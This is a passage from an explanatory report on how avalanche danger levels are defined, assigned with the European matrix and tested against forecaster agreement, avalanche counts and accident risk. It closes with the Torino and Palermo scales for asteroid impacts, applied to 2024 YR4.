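The two figures are consistent because one covers a single slope and the other a whole region. If a region has 100 similar slopes that release independently, and the chance of at least one avalanche there is 10%, each slope has only about a 0.1% chance. The slope with the "likely" avalanche is therefore about ten times as likely to release as a typical slope in the "unlikely" region. Real slopes are not independent, because one storm loads many of them at once, but the regional figure still depends on how many slopes the region contains.

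Leaving the model's likelihood words undefined also has a drawback. When Scott Thumlert, a Canadian avalanche consultant, and two colleagues surveyed avalanche professionals, respondents attached a very wide range of probabilities to the words. In 2020 the three proposed defining five such words by how many of 100 avalanche paths would release naturally.

*Assessing and Communicating Likelihood and Probability of Snow Avalanches* (Thumlert, Stefan and Langeland, 2024) proposes redefining likelihood as the chance that the start zones being assessed will release within the forecast period, whatever the size of the avalanche. A start zone is the part of a slope where an avalanche begins. The forecaster considers only the start zones where the avalanche problem is expected to exist, and expresses the chance as a percentage averaged across them.

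| Word | Average chance of release per start zone |
|---|---|
| Very likely | More than 75% |
| Likely | 50–75% |
| Fair chance, possible | 5–50% |
| Unlikely | 0.1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 0.1% |
| Excluded | At most about one in a million |

A forecast on this scale implies how many avalanches to expect, and an observer could count them. In one example from Thumlert and colleagues, a valley has about 100 start zones, and the forecaster expects wind slabs on 16 of them. If release is "likely", between 8 and 12 of those should release on average. In another example, a region has about 1,000 start zones, only 50 of which have a deep weak layer. If release is "unlikely", the expected number of avalanches is between 0.05 and 2.5, so a day without any would not prove the forecast wrong. For a single path, Thumlert and colleagues suggest asking how often it would release on days with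 similar snow and weather.

The word now means the same thing for one slope as for a mountain range, but it no longer matches its use in the 2018 model. A 1% chance on one slope, which could be called "likely" in that model, is "unlikely" on the new scale. More than half of the cells in the likelihood table would also move down a step. For example, a stubborn problem in specific terrain would change from "possible" to "unlikely".

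The percentages may be too high. Thumlert and colleagues cite a satellite study of two extreme avalanche periods near Davos, Switzerland, in which avalanches released in only 13% of the potential release area. EAWS's *Determination of the avalanche danger level in regional avalanche forecasting* (2025) reports that 6% to 17% of the mapped avalanche area was active during three periods at level 5 in the Swiss Alps. If so little of the terrain releases in the worst conditions, forecasters would rarely have reason to say "likely".

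Part of this gap comes from how researchers count releases. If a quarter of a start zone slides, it counts as one full release on the proposed scale but as 25% in a study that measures area. The scale's percentages also apply only to start zones with the problem, while the satellite study covered all potential release areas. Thumlert and colleagues still accept that their numbers may not match real release rates, and offer them as a first suggestion for discussion.

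### The European matrix

European forecasters were slow to take up the North American model, partly because it does not produce a danger level and partly because its terms translate poorly into many European languages. They already had their own look-up tables. Bavarian forecasters drew up the first one that EAWS adopted, in 2003, and others followed in 2016 and 2017. Small groups had filled these in by judgement without recording how they chose the level in each cell, and each warning service used the table it preferred or none.

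The current EAWS matrix has three inputs. Snowpack stability describes how easily an avalanche releases at a given point. It is "very poor" if avalanches release naturally or at the slightest trigger, "poor" if a single skier can set one off, "fair" if release usually takes explosives, and "good" if the snow is stable. Frequency describes how common points with that stability are: many, some, a few, or none or nearly none. Avalanche size is the largest size forecasters have to allow for, rated from 1 to 5.

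Stability and frequency together give the likelihood. Frequency resembles the spatial distribution in the North American model but measures something narrower. A weak layer may exist on every north-facing slope, while a skier could trigger it only at the few points where the snow above it is thin. The problem would then be widespread, but the frequency of poor stability could be "a few". Müller and colleagues warn that anyone who converts spatial distribution directly into frequency will probably overestimate the frequency and therefore the danger.

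EAWS has not attached percentages to the frequency words because suitable percentages depend on what researchers measure. In one analysis of stability tests, "many" meant that more than 20% of the tests showed very poor stability, and "a few" meant less than 4%. In an unpublished analysis of natural avalanches near Davos, "many" meant that more than 2.2% of potential release areas had produced an avalanche, and "a few" meant less than 0.02%. The thresholds in the two analyses differ by a factor of about 9 for "many" and 200 for "a few".

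To find the danger level, the forecaster first judges how frequent points with very poor stability are. If there are none or nearly none, the forecaster does the same for poor stability, and then for fair. If the lowest stability anywhere is good, the level is 1. The matrix therefore needs only 45 cells, covering three stability classes, three frequencies and five avalanche sizes.

#### How forecasters filled in the cells

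Müller and colleagues did not have enough data to calculate a level for each cell, so they used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. In spring 2022 they asked forecasters across Europe to give a level for each cell without first discussing it with colleagues. Forecasters who hesitated between two levels could name both, with the first counting for 67% of their vote and the second for 33%. Forecasters could also leave a cell empty if the combination seemed implausible.

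Sixty people replied. The researchers added 14 matrices from members of their own working group (five from 2019 and nine from 2022) and two from studies based on Swiss data, for a total of 76 responses from 12 countries. Fewer than 76 forecasters took part, because two responses were studies and some working group members had answered twice. Italy and Norway supplied 33 of the responses.

For each cell, the researchers took the median level. The median suits an ordinal scale because it depends only on the order of the levels, not on the distances between them. If the middle half of the responses also included a second level, the researchers printed it in brackets. The entry "3 (4)" means that the median was considerable, but many forecasters would have chosen high.

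On average, 67% of the votes in a cell went to one level, and most of the rest went to one other level. The forecasters agreed most at the extremes. Level 5 received 99% of the votes for very poor stability at many points with size 5 avalanches, and level 1 received 97% for fair stability at a few points with size 1 avalanches. Agreement was also high for two combinations that closely match the wording of the public scale. Level 4 received 85% of the votes for very poor stability at many points with size 3 avalanches, and level 3 received 84% for poor stability at some points with size 3 avalanches.

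Müller and colleagues found a clear majority for one danger level in only 18 of the matrix's 45 cells. The other 27 also list a second level. A clear majority required more than just over half the votes. For very poor stability at some points and size 3 avalanches, for instance, about two thirds of the votes went to level 3, but the remaining third was enough to add level 4 in brackets. In seven cells, the leading level received 55% of the votes or less.

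Scottish forecasters' average answers put five cells at level 5, while the Norwegian and Swiss averages put only two there. All the forecasters rated the same written combinations, so the difference comes from what they understand each level to mean, not from local snow.

The survey shows how European forecasters use the five levels, and the matrix turns their most common usage into a rule. This is a good basis for consistency between services, but it does not show that each cell has the right level, for example that conditions in a level 3 cell injure or kill more people than those in a level 2 cell.

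#### The changes of 2025

EAWS adopted a first version of the matrix in 2022, and forecasters used it for three winters. Some cells each accounted for less than 1% of cases, and survey participants had often left many of these cells empty. The version that EAWS adopted in June 2025 removes the colour from six such cells to show that their levels are uncertain. It also removes the bracketed level from four other cells, because forecasters had almost always used the main one.

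About half of the cells still have a second level. Two of them cause particular trouble because forecasters use them often. One combines poor stability at some points with size 2 avalanches and falls between levels 2 and 3. The other combines very poor stability at some points with size 3 avalanches and falls between levels 3 and 4. Both use the class "some", which Müller and colleagues consider too broad and not clearly separated from "a few" and "many".

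The 2025 definitions also include new technical descriptions of the levels, based on how forecasters have used them. Under "moderate", people can trigger avalanches in "a few [or some]" locations, and under "considerable", in "some [or many]". The new wording makes this overlap explicit, whereas the 1993 wording left a gap between the two levels. EAWS adds that the matrix works best for dry snow. For wet snow and for snow gliding on the ground, forecasters tended to choose a lower level for the same inputs.

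### From 40 cm of new snow to a level

Müller and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented forecast. Snow covers the terrain well, its surface is soft, and there is no pronounced weak layer. Over the next 24 hours, the forecaster expects 40 cm of new snow above the treeline, periods of moderate to strong north-westerly wind, and a rise in temperature from −10°C to about −3°C.

The forecaster identifies two avalanche problems. The first is the new snow, which could release on slopes of every aspect above the treeline. On very steep, sheltered slopes it may slide as loose snow, but only in small avalanches. On more open slopes it may break away as a slab that is easy to trigger and reaches size 2. The second problem is wind slabs on eastern and southern slopes, where the north-westerly wind will deposit extra snow. These could release naturally and reach size 2 or 3, depending on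 how much snow falls and where the wind puts it.

| Problem | Stability | Frequency | Largest size | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New snow, loose | Very poor | Many | 1 | 2 (3) |
| New snow, slab | Poor | Many | 2 | 3 |
| Wind slab, smaller case | Very poor | Some | 2 | 3 |
| Wind slab, larger case | Very poor | Some | 3 | 3 (4) |

When problems lead to different levels, the forecaster normally publishes the highest, which here is 3, "considerable". The uncertainty about the size of the wind slabs does not change the main level, because both sizes lead to 3, but it adds a 4 in brackets. Müller and colleagues say that a forecaster who expected the larger avalanches could reasonably choose "high". The forecaster might also go higher because both slab problems affect the eastern and southern slopes, and overlapping problems can together justify a higher level than either would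 alone. The matrix narrows the choice to 3 or 4, and the forecaster decides between them.

In the table, the loose snow gets a lower danger level than the new-snow slab, even though it is less stable and equally common, because its avalanches would be small. EAWS describes the same trade-off between stability and size in two common situations. Skiers can easily trigger small wind slabs, but these rarely bury anyone deeply, and forecasters rate them "moderate". A weak layer deep in the snowpack is hard to trigger and has few dangerous spots, but an avalanche on it is often fatal, and forecasters often rate it "considerable".

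Canadian forecasters may rate the second kind of hazard lower. Avalanche Canada, the country's public avalanche safety organization, says "moderate" can include situations where sporadic but very large avalanches are possible. This fits awkwardly with the North American scale, which lists large avalanches under "moderate" but very large ones only from "considerable" upward. Avalanche Canada therefore advises skiers to read the description of the avalanche problems as well as the level.

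### What forecasters do with uncertainty

A European forecaster who is unsure about an input can mark several cells of the matrix instead of one. The level that appears most often among the marked cells becomes the rating, and if two levels tie, the forecaster takes the higher. In one example from Müller and colleagues, the forecaster cannot decide between "a few" and "some" or between avalanche sizes 2 and 3, so they mark four cells, and the rating is level 3.

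The rule rounds up only in a tie. If two of the four marked cells were at level 2 and two at level 3, the region would be rated 3, but if only one were at level 3 and the rest at level 2, it would be rated 2. Counting cells treats each as equally plausible, although the forecaster may think one much more probable than the others. The procedure is a guide, and forecasters may depart from it. The published level does not show whether they marked one cell or four.

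The bracketed levels express a different kind of uncertainty, which arises because European forecasters disagree about what to call the same conditions. Even a forecaster who knows the stability, frequency and size exactly might end up in a cell marked "3 (4)". More snow tests would help a forecaster who has marked four cells, but they would not remove the brackets.

Canadian forecasters also rate their confidence separately. The Canadian Avalanche Association runs InfoEx, a service through which avalanche professionals share observations and hazard assessments. According to The Avalanche Review's *Avalanche Uncertainty Scale* (2024), its assessment charts include a confidence rating with three grades:

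| Confidence | Basis of the forecast |
|---|---|
| High | High-quality information about something that allows a solid judgement, although the judgement could still be wrong |
| Moderate | Plausible information from credible sources, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher grade |
| Low | Questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information, or serious concerns about the sources |

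Like CDC's confidence grades, these do not affect the level. Avalanche Canada's online tutorial describes a similar section in the public forecast, where forecasters rate their confidence as low, moderate or high. Two regions could therefore both be rated "considerable", one with high confidence after a week of good observations and the other with low confidence because hardly anyone has been into the mountains. Under the European rule, both regions could also be at level 3, but a skier could learn how much the forecasters knew about each only from the accompanying text.

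The Avalanche Review article proposes inverting the Canadian confidence grades into a scale of low, moderate and high uncertainty that guides and skiers could use themselves. It lists four sources of uncertainty: the accuracy of field data, how predictably the avalanche problem behaves, the effect of the coming weather, and the group's own knowledge. Each grade comes with advice. A group with high uncertainty should keep wide safety margins, be ready to turn around, and look for different kinds of field data, since more of the same kind adds little.

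The article also argues that uncertainty is usually greatest at "moderate" and "considerable", because an avalanche might or might not happen, and lower at both ends of the scale. This confuses confidence with probability. A forecaster with excellent data may be sure that about half of the loaded slopes will release, while one with almost no data may guess that nearly all will.

The scale that Thumlert and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. They made the "fair chance" band wide, from 5% to 50%, partly so that forecasters could use it when they are very uncertain, and they list "uncertain" among its alternative names. Without a separate confidence rating, a forecaster with strong evidence for a 30% chance of release and one who has no idea of the chance could both choose the same term.

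## How avalanche danger levels are tested

No instrument measures avalanche danger the way a thermometer measures temperature, so danger levels are hard to check. Techel, Mitterer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Spatial consistency and bias in avalanche forecasts* that a danger level describes a state of the snow that may or may not lead to an avalanche. A week at level 3 without avalanches does not prove the forecast wrong, because perhaps nobody skied over the weak spots. A single avalanche at level 1 does not prove it wrong either, since the scale allows for a few small and medium ones. At high levels, forecasters can sometimes check a rating by looking for natural avalanches. At low levels, they depend on people out on the slopes or have to dig many snow profiles and run stability tests.

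Researchers can still ask narrower questions about many ratings at once:

1. Do different forecasters give the same level to the same conditions?
2. Do days at higher levels see more and larger avalanches?
3. Does the danger to people who go out rise with the level?
4. Do readers understand how much worse each level is than the one below?
5. Are ratings that forecasters issue with low confidence wrong more often?

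A scale can pass one of these tests and fail another. Forecasters can agree on a danger level because they all made the same mistake, and an accurate scale is of little use to skiers who misread it.

### Do forecasters agree?

Inter-rater agreement is how often different assessors give the same rating to the same situation. The most direct way to measure it is to give many forecasters identical information. Lazar, Trautman and colleagues (2016), in *North American Avalanche Danger Scale*, did this with 68 people who issued public forecasts in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, about two thirds of all such forecasters there. They described ten real situations with invented place names, and for each supplied recent and forecast weather, a description and profile of the snowpack, and a week of avalanche reports. The forecasters worked alone and chose the highest danger level they expected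 in the next 24 hours.

The forecasters did not agree unanimously on any of the ten situations. They came closest on a quiet period with little new snow, which 88% rated "low" and 12% "moderate". In the other nine, the most common level received between 40% and 63% of the answers, so two forecasters picked at random would have agreed at most about 53% of the time. Most answers fell on two neighbouring levels, but in those nine situations they covered at least three, and they covered four when rain fell on new snow and when snow slowly built up over a deep weak layer.

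Forecasters within the same operation also disagreed. In ten of the thirteen operations with three or more participants, ratings for at least one situation covered three levels. US forecasters tended to choose lower levels than those from other countries and rarely used "extreme". Lazar and colleagues compared each pair of countries on each situation, and 10 of the 30 comparisons showed a difference at the 5% significance level, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

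In nine of the ten situations, the most common answer matched the level that the original forecasters had published. The published level was also a judgement, so the match is further evidence of agreement, not of accuracy. The experiment may exaggerate disagreement, because participants could not follow the snowpack all winter or discuss difficult days with colleagues, as forecasters normally do.

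#### Comparing neighbours in the Alps

Studying published forecasts avoids the artificial setting but introduces other problems. Techel and colleagues (2018) collected the levels that 23 forecast centres in the Alps had issued over four winters, covering 477 days and 281 warning regions, and counted how often neighbouring regions had the same level. Median agreement was 91% for neighbours under the same centre and 63% for those under different centres.

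Some agreement happens by chance, because forecasters used levels 2 and 3 more than 80% of the time. When the researchers drew levels at random for two neighbours, in the proportions forecasters used, the levels matched about 40% of the time. A common correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. This gives (91 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.85, for neighbours under one centre, and (63 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.38, for neighbours under different centres.

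Terrain does not explain most of the difference in agreement within and between forecast centres. Among neighbouring regions of similar size and height, danger levels matched 93% of the time within a centre and 63% of the time between centres. In Lombardy, where three Italian centres forecast areas that partly overlapped, their levels also matched 63% of the time. High agreement within a centre does not prove careful work, however, because it can result from how regions are grouped. Swiss forecasters usually sort their 117 small regions into three to five groups and give each group one description, so most neighbours automatically share a level.

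Much of the disagreement was systematic. The centre for one Lombard region, which lies between three Swiss ones, issued level 4 or 5 on 5.2% of days, while the Swiss issued those levels on less than 1.2% of days in each of the surrounding regions. A skier who crossed that border could have found a different danger level even if the snow was the same.

Part of the reason is that the centres rate areas of different sizes. The Aosta Valley in Italy has 26 small warning regions, which were at level 4 or 5 on an average of 2.3% of days. Techel and colleagues calculated that a single level for the whole valley would have been 4 or 5 on 6.8% of days if the centre had published the highest level in any region, and on 0.7% if it had published the most widespread level. The European scale did not specify which of the two a forecaster should publish.

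#### Agreement on the inputs

Forecasters can disagree when they judge the snow or when they turn that judgement into a danger level. Clark (2019), in *Exploring the link between the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard*, studied the second step in bulletins from Avalanche Canada and Parks Canada. The conceptual model doesn't cover how to assign a danger level, so Clark used decision trees to infer the rules that forecasters seemed to follow. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data by whichever input best separates the levels, such as the likelihood of avalanches or their size. The trees revealed some clear rules, but the recorded hazard assessments left much of the variation in levels unexplained. Some of that variation may come from inconsistency, and some from information that forecasters had but the model doesn't include.

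European forecasters have a matrix for the same step. *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool* (Techel, Müller and colleagues, 2026) examined how 26 warning services used it over three winters. For dry snow, the typical service departed from the matrix's main level in about 4% of cases, while Andorra, Scotland and Switzerland did so in 36% to 39%. Swiss forecasters had not adopted the matrix for daily work. They rated stability, frequency and size, but decided the danger level separately in a group discussion.

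The low figure elsewhere is weak evidence that the matrix is right. A forecaster who already has level 3 in mind can choose "many" instead of "some" weak spots and arrive at a cell that gives level 3. Services that followed the matrix closely tended to use such neighbouring cells for level 3, while others used the borderline cell and overrode the level it gave. The services that followed the matrix may have judged the snow differently or adjusted the inputs to fit the level.

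Forecasters also issued different levels for the same inputs. In the cell for poor stability at some points and size 2 avalanches, which falls between levels 2 and 3, Swiss forecasters issued level 3 in 57% of 964 cases, while those in Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino issued it in 25% of 282. Some of these services recorded their inputs on a finer scale that let them mark a case as nearly "many" or nearly "very poor". Cases marked this way received level 3 more often in both groups, so part of the apparent inconsistency comes from the width of the matrix's classes.

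Agreement was worse for wet and gliding snow. Bavarian forecasters called the stability "very poor" in 92% of cases, while a few services never used that class. Bavarian forecasters expected only size 1 avalanches in 93% of level 1 cases, compared with 13% in Tyrol. Müller and colleagues, citing Techel and others (2024), add that considerable variation remains even within individual services.

### Do higher levels see more and larger avalanches?

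A useful scale should put most avalanches on the days with high levels. The event ratio measures this by dividing a level's share of all events by its share of all days. A ratio of 1 means that the level sees as many events per day as the average day. In this invented example, a service never uses level 5:

| Level | Share of days | Share of avalanches | Event ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.1 |
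| 2 | 45% | 10% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 30% | 48% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5% | 40% | 8 |

Level 3 has the most avalanches in total, but a day at level 4 has five times as many as a day at level 3 (8 divided by 1.6) and 36 times as many as a day at level 2. The ratios rise at every step, so this scale passes the test. If forecasters had assigned the levels at random, all four ratios would be close to 1.

The size of a ratio depends partly on how often forecasters use the level. Suppose a more cautious service moves the worst third of level 3 days to level 4, and 20% of all avalanches happen on those days. Level 4 now has 15% of days and 60% of avalanches, for a ratio of 4. Level 3 has 20% of days and 28% of avalanches, for a ratio of 1.4. Both ratios have fallen, although the snow and the avalanches are the same. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a lower ratio alone that one service forecasts less accurately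 than another.

There is too little data to test level 5, the highest danger level, because its event ratio would be based on a handful of storms. Forecasters in the Alpine study issued level 5 on less than 0.1% of days and regions, and the services in the 2026 study issued it once in three winters.

The pattern may also differ between countries. Ebert, Miller and colleagues, in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, note that European guidance describes danger as increasing exponentially, or by the same factor at each level, and cite Schweizer and colleagues (2020) for the scientific view. In Colorado, Logan and Greene found that the number of observed avalanches rises roughly linearly with the danger level, according to *This time*, a summary of conference papers in the ski magazine PowderGuide. Avalanches there also tend to be larger at higher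 levels. It is unclear from the summary whether the small differences between the American and European scales explain the pattern.

How much avalanche activity increases from one level to the next matters to anyone who uses the levels. If avalanches per day rise from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 over the first four levels, level 4 is twice as active as level 2. If they quadruple at each step, level 4 is 16 times as active as level 2. Both scales would rank the days correctly, which is all an ordinal scale is meant to do.

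Avalanche counts can be incomplete because observers miss some avalanches, especially in bad weather or in valleys that nobody visits, and because people can trigger avalanches only where they go. If storms both raise the danger and hide the avalanches, the ratios for high levels will be too low. Radar and other automatic detection systems, which PowderGuide describes as increasingly available, could reduce this problem.

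### When forecasters' judgements serve as the truth

Researchers who lack good counts can compare a forecast with a level that an observer or forecaster assigns later, with more information. This is reasonable if the second judgement is independent, but often it is not. According to PowderGuide, Rudi Mair of the Tyrolean avalanche warning service reported that observers often follow the forecasters and lower their own rating only after the published level has gone down.

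Suppose a forecast is right on 60% of days, and an observer copies the published level on half of all days and judges the level correctly on the other half. The observer's ratings will match the forecast on all of the copied days and 60% of the others. That is 80% of days overall, which overstates the forecast's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

When an independent observer makes mistakes, the agreement rate can understate the forecast's accuracy. If the forecast and the observer are each right on 80% of days, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on at most 68% of days. Both are right on 64% of days and both are wrong on 4%, when they might choose the same wrong level. Researchers therefore can't learn much about accuracy from an agreement rate unless they know how the observer arrived at the second rating.

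Forecasters using the European matrix expected size 2 avalanches in 87% of cases at level 2, and their most common combination at level 4 included size 3. They had used these expected sizes to choose the level, so the figures do not show that the scale successfully predicts larger avalanches. In their 2026 paper, Techel and colleagues call this circularity inherent and conclude that nobody can formally validate the matrix, because there is no independent measurement of the level or its inputs. When a forecaster departs from the matrix, nobody can tell from the data whether the forecaster was careless, understood the terms differently, or had a good reason.

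Researchers can test danger levels against deaths and detected avalanches, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of the danger level. These data can show whether the levels separate safer days from more dangerous ones, but not whether a particular day should have been a 2 or a 3.

### Does the danger to people rise with the level?

Accident counts alone are misleading because the number of people in the mountains changes with the forecast, the weather and the day of the week. According to EAWS, about half of fatal accidents happen at level 3, which is forecast on about a third of winter days. Dividing the first share by the second would give an event ratio of about 1.5 if both figures described the same region. But if fewer people go out at level 3, the danger to each person increases by more than this ratio indicates.

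Dividing deaths by the number of tours instead of days solves this problem. Suppose that in one winter, 3 people die on 300,000 ski tours at level 2, and 4 people die on 100,000 tours at level 3. The number of deaths is almost the same, but the risk per tour is four times as high at level 3 (4 in 100,000) as at level 2 (1 in 100,000).

Winkler and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison for Switzerland, using accident records and GPS data to allow for how many people were out. Ebert and colleagues report that Winkler's team found the risk to an individual rose about fourfold from "low" (level 1) to "moderate" (level 2), and again from "moderate" to "considerable" (level 3). A tour at level 3 was therefore about 16 times as risky as one at level 1. Earlier studies had found that risk doubled or tripled with each level, which would make a tour at level 3 four to nine times as risky as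 one at level 1. EAWS's suggestion that danger "probably" doubles between levels 2 and 3 is at the low end of these per-level estimates.

This is the strongest of the tests for a skier's purposes, because it uses real harm and does not rely on forecasters judging their own work. However, it measures risk rather than hazard, as the first section defines those terms. Many skiers read the forecast and choose gentler slopes when the level is high, so the danger from the snow may rise faster from level to level than the accident figures suggest. In an exploratory calculation from 2009, Jamieson and colleagues estimated that the chance of triggering an avalanche rises about tenfold per level. Changes in behaviour could account for some of the gap between that estimate and the fourfold rise in the accident figures, but the tenfold figure comes from a simplified model and may be too high.

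GPS data can also bias the estimated number of tours at each level if the people who record their tours are more careful than those who do not, or go out on different days. The fourfold increase covers only the first three levels, so it does not show how much the risk grows at "high".

### Do readers understand the steps?

Morgan and colleagues (2023) asked users of the North American scale to rate the danger of each level from 0 to 100, and about 65% spaced the levels roughly evenly. This is hard to call an error because "danger" has no defined unit. Some respondents may simply have spread the five levels evenly across the range.

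Ebert and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability of a clearly defined event, a person triggering an avalanche while crossing a large, steep slope. They received answers from 320 users of the Scottish avalanche forecasts and valid answers from 19 of 24 professional forecasters in Scotland. The table shows the median answers, as a percentage or as a number out of 100.

| | Low | Moderate | Considerable | High | Very high |
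|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast users | 5 | 22 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Forecasters | 2 | 17 | 50 | 74 | 90 |

The users' median is 4.4 times as high at "moderate" as at "low", but only 2.3 times as high at "considerable" as at "moderate", and the factor keeps shrinking at higher levels. If the increase were exponential, the factor would stay constant. Ebert and colleagues also applied an easier test, which requires only that each increase in percentage points be larger than the previous one. About 11% of users and 4 of the 19 forecasters passed it. Even without the top level, which Scottish forecasters never use, only about 25% of users and 7 forecasters passed.

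The users' estimate for the step from "low" to "moderate" is close to the fourfold increase in personal risk found in Switzerland. They seem to have underestimated the next step, as their median answer suggests that "considerable" is only a little over twice as bad as "moderate". This error is more worrying than one at the first step would be, because so many people die at level 3. The comparison is rough, because the Swiss figure is about people's risk after they have chosen their routes and the Scottish question is about a single slope.

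Both groups also greatly overestimated the chance of triggering an avalanche. Their median answer was 50%, while Ebert and colleagues cite about 1% as a reasonable upper limit for someone who crosses an untouched slope at "considerable" without precautions. They also make a rough calculation from the figure of about 10 deaths per million days of ski touring in Switzerland. If skiers trigger 100 avalanches for each death, and each skier crosses one avalanche slope a day, they trigger 1,000 avalanches per million slopes crossed, or 0.1% averaged over all danger levels.

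Many people who believe that "moderate" means a 22% chance go out anyway. This suggests that they do not use these numbers to make decisions, or that they picture a much worse slope than the ones they ski.

The survey's design accounts for some of the result. Respondents moved a slider that accepted only whole numbers, so they could not enter 0.1%. Someone who believed in a fourfold increase at every step would have needed to enter 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, but the slider ended at 100. The question format also affected answers at "low", where people who estimated a number out of 100 slopes or 100 days gave lower answers than people who estimated a percentage. However, the slider's limits cannot explain why so many people failed the easier test, because few answers were near the bottom of the slider and that test did not require a constant factor.

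The scale's wording does not correct the misunderstanding. When Ebert and colleagues asked how many of 100 slopes would avalanche if triggering were "possible", "likely" or "very likely", users gave averages of 28, 50 and 72, and forecasters gave 23, 48 and 72. The two groups' averages were close, but individual users' answers covered almost the entire range. The European scale uses "possible" for both level 2 and level 3, so a reader who notices only that word would see no difference in likelihood between them.

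### Are low-confidence ratings wrong more often?

A confidence grade is useful only if it separates ratings that readers can rely on from ratings that may soon change. Researchers could check this by comparing error rates across the three Canadian confidence grades. The studies of agreement did not test this. Lazar and colleagues asked for a level and the main reasons for it but not a confidence grade, and the Alpine comparison used only the published levels.

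A test of whether confidence grades predict errors has to compare ratings at the same danger level. Suppose that forecasters are wrong 10% of the time at level 1 and 30% of the time at level 3, whatever their confidence. If 80% of high-confidence ratings are at level 1 and the rest are at level 3, 14% of them will be wrong. If the proportions are reversed for low-confidence ratings, 26% of those will be wrong. The grades would seem to predict errors, even though they add no information about errors for a reader who already knows the danger level.

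The test also needs many forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30%, it needs about 290 forecasts in each group. A region with one forecast a day produces about 120 in a main winter season, and few of those may have low confidence. Consecutive days also resemble each other, so the test actually needs more than 290 per group.

Deciding which ratings were wrong raises the circularity problem again. One way to avoid it is to test the resilience of the forecasts. Some services replace an evening forecast with an update the next morning. If confidence grades work, the update should change the level more often after a low-confidence forecast than after a high-confidence one. Similarly, in Switzerland two to four forecasters write independent drafts, and these should differ more on days when the forecasters report low confidence. Both comparisons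 would show whether skiers can use the confidence grade to judge how firmly to rely on the danger level, though neither would show that the final level was correct.

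## How asteroid impact risk is rated

Avalanche researchers can check danger levels against thousands of avalanches, but asteroids rarely cause damage on the ground. Astronomers still publish the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth on a particular day. They also rate the risk on two scales, the Torino scale for the public and the Palermo scale for specialists. Both scales combine likelihood and severity, and neither grades confidence separately.

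### The Torino scale

Planetary scientist Richard Binzel created the Torino scale, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 (Rayl, 2005). The scale runs from 0 to 10 and covers close encounters within the next hundred years. An asteroid's level depends on its probability of collision and on the energy it would release, which astronomers estimate from its size, density and speed.

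| Level | Heading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | The chance of a collision is effectively zero, or the object is too small to do damage |
| 1 | Normal | A routine discovery with an extremely unlikely collision |
| 2–4 | Meriting attention by astronomers | A fairly close pass (2), or at least a 1% chance of local destruction (3) or regional devastation (4) |
| 5–7 | Threatening | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
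| 8–10 | Certain collision | Local destruction (8), regional devastation (9) or global catastrophe (10) |

According to the 2000 paper *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, the scale is meant to show how much public concern a close encounter warrants. The paper recommends always reporting the level with the date of the encounter, because the date shows how urgent the matter is.

In 2005, astronomers reworded the levels. Levels 2 to 4 originally described "events meriting concern" and now describe events meriting attention by astronomers. Rayl reports that Binzel said the new version would be easier to understand and would help calm fears of doomsday collisions. NASA's copy of the revised scale, also titled *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, adds to level 1 that new observations will very likely move the asteroid to level 0, so readers learn from the definition that the rating is probably temporary.

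The levels are not ordered by expected loss. An asteroid with an even chance of causing a global catastrophe could be rated level 7, below a level 8 asteroid that is certain to hit but can destroy only a small area. Energy also measures hazard rather than risk, because an impact releases the same energy in an empty ocean as in a city.

### The Palermo scale

Specialists use the Palermo scale to decide which asteroids deserve more telescope and computer time. It compares the probability of one particular impact with the background risk, which is the chance that any asteroid of at least the same energy hits the Earth before that date:

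PS = log₁₀[*P* / (*f* × *T*)], where *f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8)

Here *P* is the probability of the impact, *T* is the number of years until it might happen, and *E* is its energy in megatons of TNT. The background rate *f* is the expected number of impacts per year with at least that energy.

A value of 0 on the Palermo scale means the impact is as likely as a background impact in the same period, whereas level 0 on the Torino scale means there is no danger. A value of −2 means the impact is 1% as likely as the background, and +2 means it is 100 times as likely.

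This merging rule is close to an expected loss. Rearranging the formula gives *P* × *E*^0.8 / (0.03 × *T*) inside the logarithm, so the value rises with probability and energy and falls as the date moves further away. If the same impact were possible in 80 years instead of 8, with the same probability, the Palermo value would be 1 lower.

Each step of 1 on the Palermo scale stands for a factor of ten, so the values are not ordinal, and an astronomer can combine them by converting them back into ratios. If an asteroid has two possible impact dates, each with a value of −1, the ratios are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the combined value is about −0.7. Torino levels cannot be added this way.

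### Asteroid 2024 YR4 on both scales

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS in Italy each calculate impact probabilities independently. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) reports that all three initially found a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. Their estimates differed by less than 20%, but this was enough for ESA and NEODyS to put the asteroid at level 1 while NASA put it at level 0.

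The table gives the later estimates. The Palermo values come from the formula, with an energy of about 8 megatons taken from Live Science's *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again*.

| Date | Impact probability | Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | 0 (NASA), 1 (ESA) | −1.96 |
| January 27, 2025 | 1.2% | 3 | −0.57 |
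| February 18 | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) | 3 | −0.16 (NASA), −0.20 (ESA) |
| February 19 | 1.5% (NASA) | 3 | −0.47 |
| February 23 | 0.004% | 0 | −3.06 |

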